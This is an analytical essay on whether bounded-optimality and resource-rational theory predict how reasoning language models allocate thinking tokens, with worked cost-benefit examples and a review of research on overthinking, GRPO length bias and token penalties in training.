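# Do bounded-optimality models predict how reasoning models allocate effort?

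## What bounded optimality is and what it predicts about thinking time

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging a decision-maker that has limited time and computing power. A machine meets the standard when its program does at least as well, on average over the problems it will face, as any other program the machine could run. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s for systems that have to act before they can finish calculating, such as game-playing programs and mail sorters. Psychologists then borrowed it to explain how people think. The theory also predicts how long a decision-maker should think, and since 2024 it has been possible to test those predictions on language models that reason in writing before they answer.

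A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace consists of tokens, the word pieces that a language model produces one at a time, and the number of tokens is the measure of the model's effort on a problem. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

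The training relies on problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest mathematics with a known final number or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the checking program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In the simplest version nobody grades the reasoning itself, and nobody charges for its length. A trace that wanders for ten pages and a trace that goes straight to the answer both earn 1, provided that neither runs into the cap on tokens at which the attempt breaks off. (Some developers do subtract a price per token, as De Sabbata and colleagues did in work that Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, summarise.)

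Models with this training often write a lot about easy questions and too little about hard ones. Overthinking means reasoning past the point where the expected gain is worth the extra time and compute. Underthinking means stopping, or leaving a promising approach, when further reasoning would still be worth the time and compute. Both definitions depend on the value of that time and compute, so length alone doesn't show that a model is overthinking. A model that solves a sum in its first line and then rechecks it for another thousand tokens is overthinking if the rechecks cannot change the answer and the time or compute they use has any value.

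### From satisficing to the value of computation

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a chooser who knows the available options, can put a value on every outcome and can compute which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that anyone performs such computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed treating the chooser's own limits as part of the problem, since some of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". For example, the amount an animal can compute restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does.

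Simon replaced the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. The chooser sets an aspiration level, looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it, a procedure later called satisficing. Somebody selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that high. Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. In two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves allow about 10^24 legal continuations, looking only for moves that lead to clearly won positions left fewer than a hundred lines to examine. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, traces the first appearance of the phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's slightly later book *Models of Man* (1957).

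The 1955 paper also contains an early form of bounded optimality and a reason to doubt it. Simon wrote that if payoffs and the cost of searching were measurable on one scale, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but an organism does not generally know these costs. An appendix works out what the house seller would need. The best price to hold out for on a given day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and carrying on optimally, and computing it takes virtually complete information about the offers still to come. A seller without that information starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts. This difficulty remains, and for a reasoning model the question is whether it can tell how hard a problem is before solving it.

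The psychologist John Anderson, who was more hopeful about optimality, asked in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) whether one can predict human thinking by assuming that it is the best response to the demands of its environment. He called his method for answering this question rational analysis. His conference paper *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* sets out six steps. The researcher specifies the goals of the cognitive system, models the environment to which it has adapted, makes minimal assumptions about computational costs, derives the optimal behaviour, checks it against the experimental literature, and repeats the process if the predictions are wrong. The method assumes a principle of rationality, that the cognitive system "operates at all times to optimize the adaptation of the behavior of the organism". Anderson treated this principle as a hypothesis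 to be judged by its predictions. He did not base it on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise.

One of the paper's examples is a stopping rule for memory. Suppose the mind goes through its memories in order of how likely each is to be the one it needs. It should stop when

P·C_R < (1 − P)·C_P

where P is the probability that the next memory is the right one, C_R the cost of missing a memory it needed and C_P the cost of pulling up a useless one. If a miss costs nine times as much as a useless retrieval, the search should end once P drops below one in ten.

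Computer scientists had been working towards a similar comparison for any step of thought, whether or not it involved memory. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Matheson, who saw that choosing what a machine computes next is itself a decision problem and applied Howard's theory of the value of information to it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea between 1988 and 1991. Their central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the best sequence of computations. When no computation has a positive value, the thinker stops and acts.

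Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, writes the quantity out with an explicit price. In slightly simplified notation:

VOC(s | h) = R(h) − [c·k(s) + E V(h′)]

Here h is what the thinker has worked out so far, s is a possible next step, and R(h) is the expected loss from answering at once. The step uses k(s) units of computation, each with a penalty of c, and leads to a new state h′. V(h′) is the lowest achievable total of expected loss and further computation penalties from that state, and E averages over the step's possible outcomes. Thinking should stop exactly when VOC is zero or less for every available step. For a reasoning model, c is the token price, which is the penalty for one more token in the same units as the reward for a right answer.

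The formula distinguishes thinking that can improve the answer from thinking that only provides information. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.8, and a recheck will shift that to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chances. The recheck provides information but cannot change the answer, because the same candidate leads either way, so its value is zero minus the penalty for computation. If there are only two candidates, a recheck that identified the correct one with certainty would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2 before the penalty. Tuisov proves that choosing computations by the information they yield can select ones whose value is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available.

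Computing V(h′) exactly is usually as hard as the original problem, so programs tend to use a one-step version, which values a step as though the thinker had to answer immediately after it. This fails when a proof needs two lemmas. Proving one lemma doesn't change the chance of a right answer, so its one-step value is negative and the thinker never begins. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, but also reported that a program for the board game Othello that relied on it soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. A crude estimate of the value of thinking can evidently be useful. Applying it token by token to a reasoning trace would be a mistake, because almost no single token changes the answer and the natural unit is a whole stretch of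 argument.

### Choosing programs

Choosing the best computation itself takes computation. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian start from this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and define bounded optimality after explaining why three other standards of rationality fall short. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given what it has observed, as if calculation took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began, so a chess program that meets this standard finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision, which is the goal that Russell and Wefald's value of computation serves. But finding that combination also takes time, and is often harder than the decision itself.

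Russell and Subramanian therefore moved the choice from actions and deliberations to programs. An agent with machine M is bounded-optimal for a set of environments E if it runs a program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

where L_M is the finite set of programs that M can run and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. Somebody has to come top of a finite list, so at least one program always meets the standard. On an ordinary computer with eight megabytes of memory there is some program that would score best at tournament chess, even though nobody knows which.

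A model that spends three thousand tokens on a trivial question has not deliberated optimally on that question, but it may still be boundedly optimal, because bounded optimality is defined by average performance over all the problems the program will meet. Showing that the model falls short requires reason to think that another program, runnable on the same network, would have saved those tokens without losing more on other problems. Repeated waste on a type of problem the model can plainly recognise is good evidence of this, while one odd trace is very weak evidence.

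Psychology got the theory back in a form that joins Anderson's method to Russell and Subramanian's standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a heuristic resource-rational for a brain B if it is

h* = argmax E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)], over all heuristics h in H_B

H_B contains the heuristics the brain can execute, and u is the utility of the resulting judgment or decision. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs (t_h), which mental resources it uses (ρ) and how valuable those resources would have been elsewhere (λ). This is an opportunity cost, because time spent on this decision is unavailable for later ones. To apply the method, the researcher describes the problem, makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and what each costs, derives the best algorithm, tests it, and refines the assumptions where its predictions fail.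 Assumptions about the mechanisms of thought, which Anderson's method kept to a minimum, are central to this one.

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning roughly solve this equation, leaving people with a simple rule they can apply without solving it themselves. A second version of the definition asks only for the heuristic that is best given the limited information these processes have had about the world, which partly answers Simon's complaint about unknown costs. *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* argues that having just a fast system and a slow one might be a sensible compromise between flexibility and the effort of choosing among systems. If that is right, a thinker that adjusts its effort in only a few coarse steps could still be using its limited resources well.

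For a reasoning model, training takes the place of evolution and learning. The theory requires training to have given the model a tendency to stop reasoning at about the right point, even if the model never calculates the value of writing another paragraph.

### A worked example and its predictions

The simplest case is a thinker that fixes its token budget in advance and then spends all of it. Russell and Subramanian prove that when time has a constant cost, the best program of their simple type runs the one procedure whose quality minus time cost is highest. Each possible token budget can count as one such procedure. All that remains is to say how quality grows with tokens, and for that we need a success curve, the probability of a right answer as a function of the tokens allowed. Take

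p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

with t in thousands of tokens. The number τ expresses how hard the problem is for this particular model: after τ thousand tokens the chance of success has reached 63%. A right answer earns 1, and the token price is c = 0.01 per thousand. The net value of a budget t is then 1 − e^(−t/τ) − ct. It grows as long as the next token adds more to the chance of success than it costs, and it peaks where the two are equal:

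(1/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = c, which gives t* = τ·ln(1/(cτ))

If cτ is 1 or more, even the first token is not worth its price and the best budget is zero.

| Difficulty τ | Best effort (thousand tokens) | Chance of success at that effort | Reward minus token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 23 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 37 | 37 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 80 | 18 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Effort rises with difficulty until τ = 1/(c·e), about 37 with these numbers. Beyond that point, the thinker should give up sooner as problems get harder. The length of thinking therefore does not identify a problem's difficulty. A problem with τ = 7 should get nearly the same budget as one with τ = 80, some 18 or 19 thousand tokens, although the thinker will solve the easier problem 93% of the time and the harder one 20% of the time. An experiment limited to problems of moderate difficulty will show only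 the rise in effort and miss the fall, which is the more distinctive prediction.

If a right answer earns R instead of 1, the best effort becomes τ·ln(R/(cτ)). This depends on the reward R and the penalty on thinking c only through their ratio, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. On any problem the thinker was already attempting, doubling the reward adds τ·ln 2 to the best effort, or 0.7 thousand tokens when τ is 1 and 6.9 thousand when τ is 10. The problem with τ = 100, which was not worth starting before, now warrants 69 thousand. Higher stakes should therefore increase effort mainly on hard problems.

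As the penalty per token approaches zero, the optimal budget grows without limit, so the model should reason up to whatever cap is set. This prediction is strict only while more tokens still help. Once the success curve is flat and tokens carry no penalty, longer traces are as good as shorter ones, and the theory doesn't predict where the model should stop. Many stopping points are therefore consistent with the theory on easy questions, where models finish the useful work early. The curve may also turn downward. Russell and Subramanian's agent keeps the answer from the best procedure it has run, so more time can never make its answer worse. A reasoning model has no such safeguard and can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it can reason too long even when tokens carry no penalty.

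Several problems may also share a single token budget. The best division equalises marginal returns, so the last token given to each problem adds the same amount to the chance of success. A problem gets no tokens if even its first ones would add less than that. With ten thousand tokens for two equally rewarded problems, τ = 1 and τ = 10, the easier should get 3 thousand and the harder 7 thousand. The expected number of right answers is then 1.45, against 1.39 for an even split. If the budget shrinks to 2 thousand, all of it should go to the easier problem. Tuisov warns that ranking computations by value per unit of resource used is not optimal in general. It works here because returns on both problems diminish from the first token. The rule fails when a problem yields nothing for its first several thousand tokens, and the best plan may then be either to give that problem enough tokens to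 get past that stretch or to give it none.

The shape of these results depends on fixing the budget in advance. Suppose instead that a thinker recognises a right answer as soon as it appears. With this success curve, the rate of success, given none so far, stays constant at 1/τ per thousand tokens, so if the work was worth starting, it remains worth continuing. The thinker therefore works until it succeeds on any problem with τ below 100, spending τ thousand tokens on average, and doesn't attempt harder ones. Effort still rises with difficulty up to that threshold, but then drops straight to zero instead of tapering.

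When the thinker is uncertain about the problem, there is again a limit to how long it should think. Suppose that half of the problems have τ = 10, the other half have no solution, and the thinker can't tell them apart. The longer it reasons without success, the more likely it is that the problem has no solution, and it should give up after 10·ln 9, or about 22 thousand tokens.

### The training objective and the user's objective

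All of these numbers depend on a reward and a penalty for thinking time, which someone has to specify. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function defines the problem the designer set out to solve, and the agent need not represent it. There are at least two candidates for a reasoning model's utility function, the objective its developer used in training and what its user wants. Behaviour that is optimal for the training objective can be wasteful given what the user wants.

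If training rewards a right answer with 1 and doesn't penalize tokens up to a cap of 32 thousand, running to the cap maximizes the model's expected reward on the problem with τ = 1. For a user who also values a right answer at 1 but pays 0.01 per thousand tokens, running to the cap costs 0.32 and leaves a net value of 0.68. A budget of 4.6 thousand tokens would have left 0.94. The user can fairly call this overthinking, even though the developer can fairly say that the model is doing what its training rewarded.

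The mismatch can also make a model think too little. If training penalized a model 0.01 per thousand tokens, it should stop after 18 thousand tokens on the problem with τ = 80. But if the answer is worth ten times as much to the user as the value used in training, the model should use 202 thousand tokens.

A finding that models waste tokens is not evidence against bounded optimality until we specify which objective the model should optimize. The training objective is a more promising basis than the user's for predicting how models allocate tokens, because it shaped that behavior. The user's objective is the standard for judging whether the behavior is good. However, bounded optimality for the training objective is an assumption, and training may leave models far from it.

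### Whether any behaviour could refute the theory

The main objection concerns this freedom in choosing objectives. Bowers and Davis raised it in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) against a related family of theories, which hold that the mind combines prior beliefs with evidence in the statistically best way and then acts to maximise some utility. They argued that modellers can change the priors, the treatment of the evidence and the utilities after seeing the data, and so make almost any behaviour look nearly optimal.

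One of Bowers and Davis's examples is penalty kicks in football. Goalkeepers save most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet the great majority jump early. An earlier analysis explained this with a utility function that includes how the keeper feels afterwards, since conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but they object that if keepers had waited, the analyst would have credited them with minimising goals and judged them optimal in that case too.

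Something similar happened in vision research. One model explained why objects seem slower at low contrast by assuming that people expect slow movement. When other experimenters found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, one of the modellers and a new co-author replied that an expectation that rises at high speeds would fit this result too.

An analyst who is free to choose the token price can use the same trick. In the worked example, any effort t above zero is optimal at the price c = (1/τ)·e^(−t/τ). With τ = 1, spending 8 thousand tokens on a problem is optimal at a price of about 0.0003 per thousand, and spending 2 thousand is optimal at about 0.14. Inferring the price from a model's behaviour therefore can't test whether that behaviour is optimal.

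Bounded optimality becomes testable when the same price has to apply to several problems. The model that spent 8 thousand tokens at τ = 1 should spend 57 thousand at τ = 10 if the price and reward stay the same. If it spends only 20 thousand, the price implied by the harder problem is forty times the price implied by the easier one, so no single price fits both. Economists call this kind of check a revealed-preference test, because it tests whether one set of preferences could have produced a whole series of choices. An analyst could still make the choices fit by letting the price vary from problem to problem, but then any amount of thinking could be called optimal.

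The better reply is to fix the quantities before looking at the data. Anderson argued that the assumptions of rational analysis mostly concern what lies outside the head, so others can check them independently. Researchers can check far more of these assumptions for reasoning models than for people. The developer knows the reward, and whether it penalizes token use, because both are written into the training code. The available steps are tokens, which anyone can count. An experimenter can estimate a success curve by cutting traces off at various lengths and making the model answer, then use the curve to predict effort on problems not yet run. The weak spot is the model's own information about difficulty. Nobody can observe it directly, so an analyst could assume whatever would excuse a failed prediction.

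The fifth step of resource-rational analysis, refining the assumptions when the predictions fail, calls for caution for the same reason. Lieder and Griffiths allow an analysis to end while performance still deviates substantially from the prediction, if the researchers have made reasonable attempts to model the constraints accurately. They fairly describe the approach as a methodological device, not a finished theory of cognition, so failed predictions cannot refute it as they can refute a particular model with a particular penalty on thinking time.

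Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had misdescribed the aims of Bayesian modelling and had not compared it with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, whatever the stated aims, researchers in practice treat a model's success as evidence that people are optimal.

A reasoning model could also have learned how long to think from its training texts, in which easy exercises have short solutions, harder ones have long solutions, and hopeless ones get a brief admission of defeat. Its effort would then rise and fall with difficulty as in the worked example, without any trade-off between gain and cost. But this habit gives no reason to expect effort to grow by τ·ln 2 when the reward doubles or the price halves. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two explanations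 by changing the price or the reward, but not by varying difficulty alone.

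## Easy questions and the price of tokens in training

Research on overthinking in reasoning models began with trivial arithmetic. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked reasoning models and conventional language models to add 2 and 3. The reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average, about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer. One response, from the Qwen team's QwQ-32B-Preview, used 901 tokens and contained thirteen solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was right. Later ones counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, redid the sum in binary and Roman numerals, or repeated an earlier method.

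The researchers then gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH500 (high-school competitions). Another language model split each response into solutions, which are passages that each state an answer. Most responses had two to four solutions. The first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 39% of the whole response.

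Checking an answer can be worthwhile even if the answer turns out to be right, because the decision to check comes before anyone knows whether it is. QwQ wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem on MATH500, roughly half of them after the first right answer. If 1,200 tokens of rechecking correct even 5% of answers, rechecking is worthwhile at any token price below about 0.04 per thousand, which is four times the price in the worked example above. This argument doesn't justify rechecking 2 + 3, because a recheck has almost no chance of changing the answer and the question is easy to recognise as trivial.

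The distribution of rechecks across problems is harder to justify than their number. Rechecking is most useful when the first answer is doubtful, yet QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest. R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because solutions to harder problems were longer. Rechecking short solutions more often might make sense because it uses fewer tokens, but only if the model is penalized for using tokens.

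To prove that a model falls short of bounded optimality, researchers must find a better program that the same network could run. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained QwQ to prefer trimmed versions of its own correct responses, which cut its token use on MATH500 by 48.6% with no loss of accuracy. The retrained model is better for any user who pays for tokens, but it scores the same as the original under a reward that counts only correct answers.

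### Later measurements

Newer measurements also show that the useful part of a trace ends early. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut traces from six open models of 2025 at many points and had the model answer sixteen times from each point. On average, 78.8% of the tokens on MATH500 came after the trace first reached its highest accuracy, compared with 57.2% on the harder problems of AIME, an American olympiad-qualifying exam. Most of these later steps left accuracy unchanged, though some lowered it. The share on MATH500 ranged from 45% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 92% for Qwen3-30B, so learning to reason does not inevitably produce this much waste.

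Estimates of how much reasoning is redundant depend on what counts as useful. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that, across five models, 41–52% of tokens come after the model's provisional answer first matches its final one. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched 1,880 correct traces from four models for the shortest opening from which the model, when forced to answer, gets the problem right. By this measure, 61–93% of the steps were redundant, and in six of eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its first step. But a model that answers correctly after one step may have been able to answer with none, and a single correct forced answer can also be luck. When a different model without reasoning training had to answer from the same openings, the redundant share fell to 31–60%.

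*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalizes both overthinking and underthinking. The easy half has 133 simple mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those that a conventional model answered correctly eight times out of eight. The hard half has 60 competition problems and 550 puzzles. The researchers chose puzzle types on which a small reasoning model beat a much larger model that answers without reasoning.

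On the easy half of the benchmark, a right answer after n tokens of reasoning scores 1 − n/1000, or zero if n is 1,000 or more. This amounts to a token price of 1 per thousand tokens, a hundred times the price in the worked example. The hard half has no token penalty. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, which stays close to the lower score. OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 33 models at 71.1%, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B at 68.3%. Qwen3-235B scored 23.2% with reasoning and 31.7% without it, because its long traces on easy questions lost it most of the points there.

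Because the benchmark uses one price for easy questions and another for hard ones, a low score doesn't show that a model violates bounded optimality. Its raw figures are more informative. For three models that can run in either mode, they give the token price at which reasoning on the easy questions would just pay for itself:

| Model | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Break-even price per thousand tokens |
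|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 0.027 |

At a price of 0.01, two of the three models do slightly better by reasoning than by not reasoning. But these are averages over the whole trace. If the gain comes early, as the truncation experiments suggest, the last several hundred tokens add less than their price, even when that price is very low. On the hard half of the questions, the same models gained between 26 and 37 percentage points from reasoning.

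Aggarwal and colleagues also increased the number of options in multiple-choice questions from four to twelve by adding irrelevant ones. Reasoning grew almost linearly, by 42 tokens per added option, or some 340 tokens for all eight. Models also reasoned much longer on simple questions with numerical answers than on other simple questions, but in four of five models the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics has taught models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty. A reasoner with limited computation could reasonably rely on rough signs of difficulty, but an irrelevant option is a poor sign, and rejecting it has almost no value.

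Models from 2026 are more accurate on easy questions, so reasoning has less room to improve their accuracy. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B answered 97% of 200 school science questions correctly without reasoning and 99.5% with it, a gain of five questions, but took 26 times as long with reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Flash went from 98% to 99%, a gain of two questions, and took 15 times as long. Both models ran at high effort settings, which account for some of the excess reasoning. There are also signs of better allocation. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2's token use rose in proportion to input size on tasks it could not solve without reasoning, but did not rise with size on tasks it could, such as finding a maximum.

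### Free tokens, a biased loss and copied habits

Bounded optimality offers a simple explanation for long traces on easy questions: the training reward did not penalise extra tokens, so a short correct answer scored no higher than a long one.

Zhai and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that such a reward makes endless reasoning optimal. In their model, a problem needs K successful moves, and each attempt at a move succeeds with probability p. They present a theorem that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal unless the reward includes a penalty for length. The theorem is false as stated, because a policy that keeps trying until it has K successes and then stops always gets the full reward, after K/p attempts on average. With K = 3 and p = 1/2, that is six attempts. The argument would need a policy that cannot detect when it has finished, so that every further attempt adds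 a little to the chance of success.

A thinker that faces no penalty for using tokens should run to the token cap, but the traces on easy questions end after several hundred or a couple of thousand tokens, far short of the usual caps. The lack of a penalty therefore explains why training did not remove the useless part of a trace, but not why models write it in the first place. This explanation also predicts that once training penalizes tokens, traces should shorten by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty and on what the tokens were contributing.

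A different explanation blames an error in the learning algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to one question and gives response i an advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean R) / std R

where R_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The algorithm also divides each response's contribution by its length. Suppose two of four responses are right, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong response of 100 tokens then receives a push of −0.01 per token, but a wrong response of 1,000 tokens only −0.001. Long wrong answers get off lightly, while among right answers the short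 ones get the stronger encouragement. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of an older algorithm, PPO, whose formula does not contain it.

If this bias were the main cause, traces would lengthen mostly when they are wrong, and correcting the loss would stop the growth without penalizing tokens. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version that drops the divisions by length and standard deviation. Responses lengthened under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had nearly levelled off, while the corrected version limited their length and made wrong answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise finds that training on wrong and right responses together gives longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large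 Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the bias lengthens responses most on hard training sets, because many attempts there fail.

The bias exists, but it cannot directly cause a model to write thirteen solutions to 2 + 3. When every response in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, so the algorithm favours none of them. When some are wrong, it favours shorter correct responses over longer ones.

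Models may also have learned to be long-winded from text. If so, the habit should exist before any reinforcement learning, training on long examples should spread it even without reward, and it should depend more on a question's surface features than on the value of further thought. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "Aha" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, though its responses containing such reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The 42 tokens per irrelevant option also fit this explanation.

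*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how the habit reaches easy questions. On questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of training, responses grew longer as training went on, even though GRPO gives no push on such questions. Supervised training on worked examples, which uses no reward, had the same effect. During reinforcement learning, words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on both easy and hard questions, with more growth on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a habit learned on hard questions, where hesitation and checking help, spreads to easy ones because a single network handles both. Their evidence is a correlation between word counts and length, but their explanation fits the lack of push on easy questions better than any based on a reward for those questions.

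These accounts are compatible. Models learn the habit of checking from training text, training on hard questions reinforces it, and the biased loss makes failed attempts longer. Training does not penalize token use, so nothing counteracts these effects.

### Putting a price on tokens

The obvious test is to charge for tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their reward directly from the value of computation. For a question x, a right answer y and a chain of reasoning z, it is

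R(x, y, z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, with or without the chain, l(z) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is the penalty per token, set at 0.1. The reward is how much the chain raises the log-probability of the right answer, minus the penalty for the chain's length.

The training loop starts with a base model, Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with a few worked examples. The model writes four chains for each question and scores them with the formula. The researchers discard the chains that score below the question's average and fine-tune the original model on the rest. The new model then writes the next batch of chains. The researchers ran five rounds on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

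The paper's abstract reports token savings of 23–45% across three models, but its results table covers two base models and supports 23–42%. The models trained with a token penalty wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than models trained with the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a similar loop that selects reasoning chains by correctness alone. They wrote 35% and 42% fewer than models that were prompted with worked examples and did not receive this training. Their accuracy was about 2 or 3 percentage points above STaR's and 7 to 15 points above that of the prompted models. The reasoning chains averaged 146 to 262 tokens, much shorter than those of R1 or o3.

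The formula is also close to an ordinary length penalty. The term log π(y | x) is the same for all four chains on a question, so it disappears when the average is subtracted. Which chains are kept therefore depends only on how likely each one makes the right answer and on a penalty for its length. To get the same score as another chain, a chain ten tokens longer must make the right answer about 2.7 times as likely.

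Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, wanted a model whose effort a user could set. They added an instruction to each training question to spend a given percentage of effort, r, between 20% and 100%. The model then wrote sixteen traces, and a right answer earned its reward only if the trace was shorter than

2.5 × r × (mean length of the correct traces for that question)

At r = 0.2, a trace must be less than half as long as the average correct trace, while at r = 1 it can be up to two and a half times as long. The limit depends on the problem, so if correct traces average 400 tokens on one question and 8,000 on another, the limits at r = 0.2 are 200 and 4,000 tokens. It also tightens during training as correct traces get shorter.

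After training, both token use and accuracy rose with r, and the models matched the original models' accuracy on mathematics with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. At full effort, a 1.5-billion-parameter version used only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

The researchers also tried a fixed penalty on a model of that size. Each prompt included the question's value, p, from 1 to 5 points, and the reward was 1 for a right answer, minus λ/p per token. With λ = 0.0001, traces became shorter, but their length did not vary with p. With λ = 0.001, length did vary with p, but within a narrow range. Traces also fell below 2,000 tokens on every problem set, and accuracy was much lower.

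The failure at the small penalty is a problem for bounded optimality. With the success curve of the worked example and τ = 1, the best effort is 2.3 thousand tokens at one point and 3.9 thousand at five, a rise of 70% that should be easy to see. Kleinman and colleagues do not test why it failed to appear, but the arithmetic of GRPO, their training algorithm, suggests a reason. When every response in a group is right, R_i = 1 − (λ/p)·T_i, where T_i is the response's length, and the advantage becomes

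A_i = −(T_i − mean T) / std T

Both λ and p cancel out, so on questions that the model always gets right, the push towards brevity is equally strong whatever the size of the penalty or the number of points the prompt promises. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with both right and wrong responses, where a small penalty has little effect compared with the difference between right and wrong. A penalty ten times larger can have an effect comparable to that difference, which would explain why effort then responded to p. The penalty per token written into the reward is therefore not always the one that training applies, which makes it less likely that an analyst can find the applied penalty just by reading the code.

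L1, a method that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025, trains a model to match or stay under a token count stated in the prompt. The user controls the length but has to judge how hard the problem is. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran an L1 version of Qwen3-8B on their benchmark, tokens fell by 45% on the easy half and by 65% on the hard half, where accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 34.6%. AdaptThink, which also adds a length term to the reward, did far better on another model. It cut tokens by 82% on the easy half and by 13% on the hard half, where accuracy rose slightly. On easy questions outside mathematics, however, it cut tokens by only 37%.

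### Would any length penalty do the same?

Shorter traces after training with a token penalty are weak evidence for bounded optimality, because almost any pressure towards brevity produces them. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their tokens on the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench by 23% without changing their accuracy there. Wu and colleagues shortened traces without a token penalty in the reward. When every response to a training question was right, they cut off any that was more than three standard deviations longer than the average, so a response cut off before its answer lost its reward. This affected about 0.5% of responses. Combined with adjustments to keep training stable and a cap of 8,000 tokens, which also encourages brevity, the change reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's tokens on MATH500 from 4,026 to 1,293, while accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.3%.

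The gain in accuracy raises another difficulty. On a fixed success curve that never falls with more reasoning, a token penalty can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. Where accuracy rises, either some of the removed reasoning was harmful or the extra training improved the model in other ways, and a comparison with the original model mixes these effects with that of the penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that plain penalties often do lower accuracy. The theory allows for this, since a model that weighs accuracy against token use should give up some right answers that take too many tokens, but any crude pressure that cuts useful reasoning along with the rest would also lower accuracy.

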